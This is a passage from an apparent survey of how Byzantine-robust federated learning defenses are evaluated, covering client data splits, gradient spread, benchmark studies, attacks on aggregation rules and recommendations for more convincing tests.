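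Fang, Cao and colleagues introduced a third way to split the data in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020). They divide the clients into C groups, one for each class. An image goes to its own class's group with probability q, and to each other group with probability (1 − q)/(C − 1). Within a group, clients receive images at random. With ten classes, setting q = 0.9 gives each group 90% of its data from its own class and about 1.1% from each of the other nine, while q = 0.1 makes the data IID.

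*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the Fang and Dirichlet splits by dividing CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. With the Fang split, every client had about 500 images, and clients in the same group had nearly the same mix of classes. With the Dirichlet split, the number of images and the number of classes varied widely between clients, as they do in federated datasets collected from real users. Khan and colleagues therefore consider the Dirichlet split more realistic.

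### How does α relate to the spread of gradients?

In all three splits, images with the same label come from the same source, whichever client holds them. A client's gradient is then roughly the weighted average of class gradients described earlier. If every client held a single class, chosen at random, the expected spread of the client gradients would be V, the mean squared distance of the class gradients from their average.

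A Dirichlet draw makes the label proportions less extreme. Their variances and covariances are 1/(Cα + 1) times what they would be with one class per client, so the expected spread is

V/(Cα + 1).

In the Fang split, a client's gradient lies (Cq − 1)/(C − 1) of the way from the average to its own class's gradient, and the spread is V times the square of this fraction. Both formulas assume equally common classes, many equally weighted clients, and gradients without sampling noise. With ten classes, they give:

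| Split | Expected spread, as a share of V |
|---|---|
| One class per client | 100% |
| Fang, q = 0.9 | 79% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 50% |
| Fang, q = 0.5 | 20% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 17% |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 9% |
| Dirichlet, α = 10 | 1% |

The same α can therefore produce a large spread on one dataset and a small one on another. At α = 0.1, the spread is 50% of V with ten classes but 9% with 100. V also depends on the dataset and the model. If a network learns to classify every digit in MNIST almost perfectly, all the class gradients become small, and so does the spread at any α. On a harder dataset, the class gradients may stay large throughout training.

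Even the spread doesn't fully describe a split. Khan and colleagues trained a model with the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, with 20 attackers among 100 clients. The attackers used a method that Fang and colleagues had tailored to the trimmed mean.

| Split | Expected spread | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, q = 0.9 | 79% of V | 84% | 75% |
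| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 50% of V | 86% | 59% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the greater heterogeneity of the Dirichlet clients, whose scattered updates make malicious ones easier to hide. But the Fang split has the larger mean squared spread for the same V, according to the formulas, so some other property of the Dirichlet split probably matters, such as the unequal client sizes or the absence of large groups with nearly identical data.

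### What do these splits leave out?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that clients' data can differ in labels, inputs, quality and quantity. For example, a large hospital may have more patients than a small one and diagnose them more accurately. Simulated splits usually vary only the labels, and sometimes the quantity. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) gave all clients the same amount of data to match most earlier work on robustness.

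In practice, clients' inputs often differ. Two people write the digit 7 differently, and two scanners produce different images of the same tissue. Hospitals may also follow different labeling rules. When a researcher only splits one consistently labeled dataset, no client's labels contradict another's, so a large enough network can reach the favorable case G = 0 described earlier. A split by label can therefore make early training very difficult without creating the permanent disagreement that causes the unavoidable error.

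Researchers can add these differences deliberately. Werner and colleagues, for example, rotated the images of some groups and shifted the labels of others, though they were testing personalized models.

Simulations also tend to have many more clients than medical collaborations. The seven healthcare datasets in FLamby connect between two and six institutions each, while Malkani describes standard tests as having 20 to 100 simulated clients. Some attacks don't work in such small groups. With one attacker among four or six hospitals, the usual ALIE formula gives a shift of zero standard deviations, so the attacker sends the exact average, which does no harm and therefore doesn't test the defense.

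### How do published tests differ?

Each row of the next table describes one experiment or group of experiments from a paper that may contain others. One row comes from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), in which the server learns how much weight to give each client.

| Paper | Data | Clients | Split | Byzantine share | Attacks | Worst result over attacks? |
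|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues, bucketing | MNIST | 25 | sorted by label | 20% | five | no |
| *Blades* | two image sets, phone motion data | 60 or 30 | IID, Dirichlet, natural | 0–40% | six | no |
| Allouah and colleagues, *Fixing by Mixing* | MNIST | 17 | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 24% | five | yes |
| Peng and colleagues | MNIST | 10 | one class per client, Dirichlet | 10% | label flipping | only one attack |
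| Khan and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 100 | Fang, Dirichlet | 20% | two | no |
| *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* | CIFAR-10 | 16 | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 and 10 | 0 or 25% | random noise | only one attack |
| Parsa and colleagues | MNIST | 200 | q = 0.9 | 40% | reversed gradients | only one attack |
| Chen and colleagues | six image, text and tabular sets | 100, ten per round | Dirichlet, α = 0.9 | 1–10% | six backdoors | no |
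| Malkani | three medical sets | 4 or 6 | natural | 17–50% | five types | no, mostly averages |

These settings differ so much that accuracies from different rows aren't comparable. A defense that keeps 90% accuracy with 10% attackers isn't necessarily better than one that keeps 75% with 40% attackers. The choice of attack matters just as much. In *Fixing by Mixing*, the geometric median alone did well under ALIE but much worse under another of the five attacks.

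### What did the benchmark studies find?

Li, Ngai and Voigt compared eight aggregation rules under five attacks, both with clients that send single gradients and with clients that take several local steps. On IID data, their own clustering method withstood most attacks. On non-IID data, every rule did significantly worse, and some failed even without attackers. All clients took part in every round, so the study doesn't cover the risks of client sampling described earlier.

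*Blades* extended this work to about 1,500 training runs with six rules and six attacks. Whether an attack worked often depended on how clients trained. On Fashion-MNIST, sign flipping did little harm when clients sent single gradients, even when 30% of clients were attackers. When clients took 20 local steps, 15% attackers were enough to disrupt four of the six rules. ALIE was strong when clients sent single gradients but weaker when they took local steps.

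Researchers had tested some defenses with only one type of client update. The original tests of DnC, a defense that filters updates, used single gradients and up to 20% attackers. In the *Blades* experiments with local steps, DnC failed on Fashion-MNIST when only 5% of clients were sign-flipping attackers.

The main comparison in *Blades* used IID data, so it provides little evidence about heterogeneity. To test its effect, Li and colleagues varied α for the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10 and found the attack much more effective at α = 0.1. They also traced some failures to the training setup. Four rules failed on Fashion-MNIST when 10% of clients sent random noise, partly because honest clients' gradients grew out of control. Gradient clipping and batch normalization, which rescales values inside a network, reduced the problem.

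Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defenses and found that about half used IID data, about 30% used only MNIST, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as flipped labels or random noise. Only 4% reported results for individual clients. MNIST can make a weak defense look strong. With 20% of clients attacking, the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST when clients took local steps, but lost up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Newer work includes harder datasets, though MNIST remains common. For example, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* uses MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

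The survey builds on an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023). That paper's case study was a single defense, FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that FedRecover did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but faltered on more complex data such as CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on plain averaging. In their idealized setting, with IID data and reliable clients, several attacks succeeded almost everywhere. Their practical setting added label skew, slow devices, lost connections and random selection of attackers, and the attacks became less reliable, especially on Purchase100 and Texas100, two tabular datasets with 100 classes each.

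Label skew probably doesn't explain the change on these two datasets. At α = 0.9, the formula gives an expected spread of only about 1% of V with 100 classes, compared with 10% for CIFAR-10 and 22% for AG-News, which has four classes. The other changes probably mattered more, but the experiment can't separate their effects because it introduced them together. It also can't show how robust rules would perform, since the server used none.

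### Does the split change the ranking?

In MNIST tests without attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues found that the geometric median beat Krum by 0.7 points on IID data, but Krum beat the geometric median by 7.3 points when they sorted the same data by digit. Testing only one split would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the other.

Rankings also change between studies. Krum was ahead of the coordinate-wise median on the sorted MNIST data but far behind it on the PathMNIST data of Abed and colleagues, again without attackers. The dataset and the model changed along with the split, so the split may not be the main reason the ranking changed.

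The label-flipping tests by Peng and colleagues, described earlier, are a clearer example because the ranking of plain averaging and the robust rules changed with the Dirichlet parameter while the dataset stayed the same.

### Tests on natural splits

Malkani notes that very few studies combine Byzantine attacks with the natural divisions of clinical data. The hospital audit described earlier is one of them. Outside medicine, researchers have often used FEMNIST, in which each client holds one person's handwriting.

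Khan and colleagues used 300 FEMNIST writers to test FLDetector, a defense that predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too much. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector found every attacker and removed no honest clients. On FEMNIST, it found no attackers. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates are farther apart on FEMNIST, so malicious ones are harder to distinguish. However, FEMNIST also has 62 classes instead of ten, which would make it a harder task even if all clients wrote alike.

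A natural split is not always a harder test than a simulated one. The motion data in *Blades* come from 30 people who each carried a phone while walking, sitting or lying down. Most rules kept higher accuracy on these data than on CIFAR-10, probably because recognizing six activities is easier.

### The case for simulation

In a simulation, researchers can change α and keep everything else the same. Real hospitals can differ in size, patients, equipment and labeling at once, so if a defense fails on their data, researchers can't easily tell which difference caused the failure. Researchers can also repeat a simulation with newly drawn clients, whereas the heart data has only one set of four hospitals. Malkani's 20 random seeds show how much the results vary between training runs, but not how they would vary with other hospitals.

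Simulated clients can also be more extreme than real ones. Few real users would have images from only one class, as some simulated clients do. A defense that works in this case is likely to work when label proportions differ less, but it may still fail when clients label similar images differently.

A failure in a simulation is stronger evidence than a success. Krum's loss of accuracy on sorted MNIST data proves that it can do harm without any attackers, even if no real collaboration has data like that. A success shows only that a defense worked for the chosen split, dataset and attacks.

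### What would a convincing test report?

To test robustness, researchers would need several splits of the same dataset: IID data, moderate and severe label skew, and at least one split with different inputs or labeling rules. They would add a natural split if one exists for a similar task. Each random seed should also produce a new split, because a single draw can be unusual. For example, if ten classes are divided among ten clients, two of them attackers, by a separate Dirichlet draw for each class with α = 0.1, the attackers have a 32% chance of holding more than 90% of the data for at least one class. The model may then fail on that class whatever defense the server uses.

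In a simulation, researchers know which clients are honest, so they can measure the spread of honest gradients and the squared average gradient throughout training. These measurements give lower bounds on the G and B that the theory requires, and let researchers compare splits of different datasets. They should be made with full gradients or large batches, because sampling noise inflates the spread.

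Attacks should be designed for the defense being tested. Khan and colleagues built one for FLDetector in which attackers send the update that the server predicts, plus a small harmful change. On MNIST with 20% attackers and single gradients, FLDetector then missed every attacker and wrongly removed 45% of the honest clients. In the *Blades* study, attackers got past SignGuard, a defense that checks what share of an update's coordinates are positive, by flipping half of the signs while keeping that share the same. A paper should report each defense's worst result over all attacks, including one designed for it.

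Average accuracy can hide which clients and classes an attack harms most. Khan and colleagues made one CIFAR-10 class ten times as common as each of the others and attacked the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, but the average over classes was only 27%, because the model still recognized the common class fairly well. On FEMNIST, the attack lowered the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended below 66%. Papers should report results for each client and each class.

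Results also depend on when researchers measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues average accuracy over the last tenth of training and report how much it varies during that period. This is fairer than reporting accuracy from the best round, which is what *Fixing by Mixing* did.

A paper should also include two control runs like those in Malkani's audit. In one, every client is honest but the server still uses the defense. In the other, the attackers are absent.

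Such a test is practical for small models. Running four defenses on five splits with five seeds, for each of five attacks and the two controls, takes 700 training runs, less than half the number in the *Blades* study.
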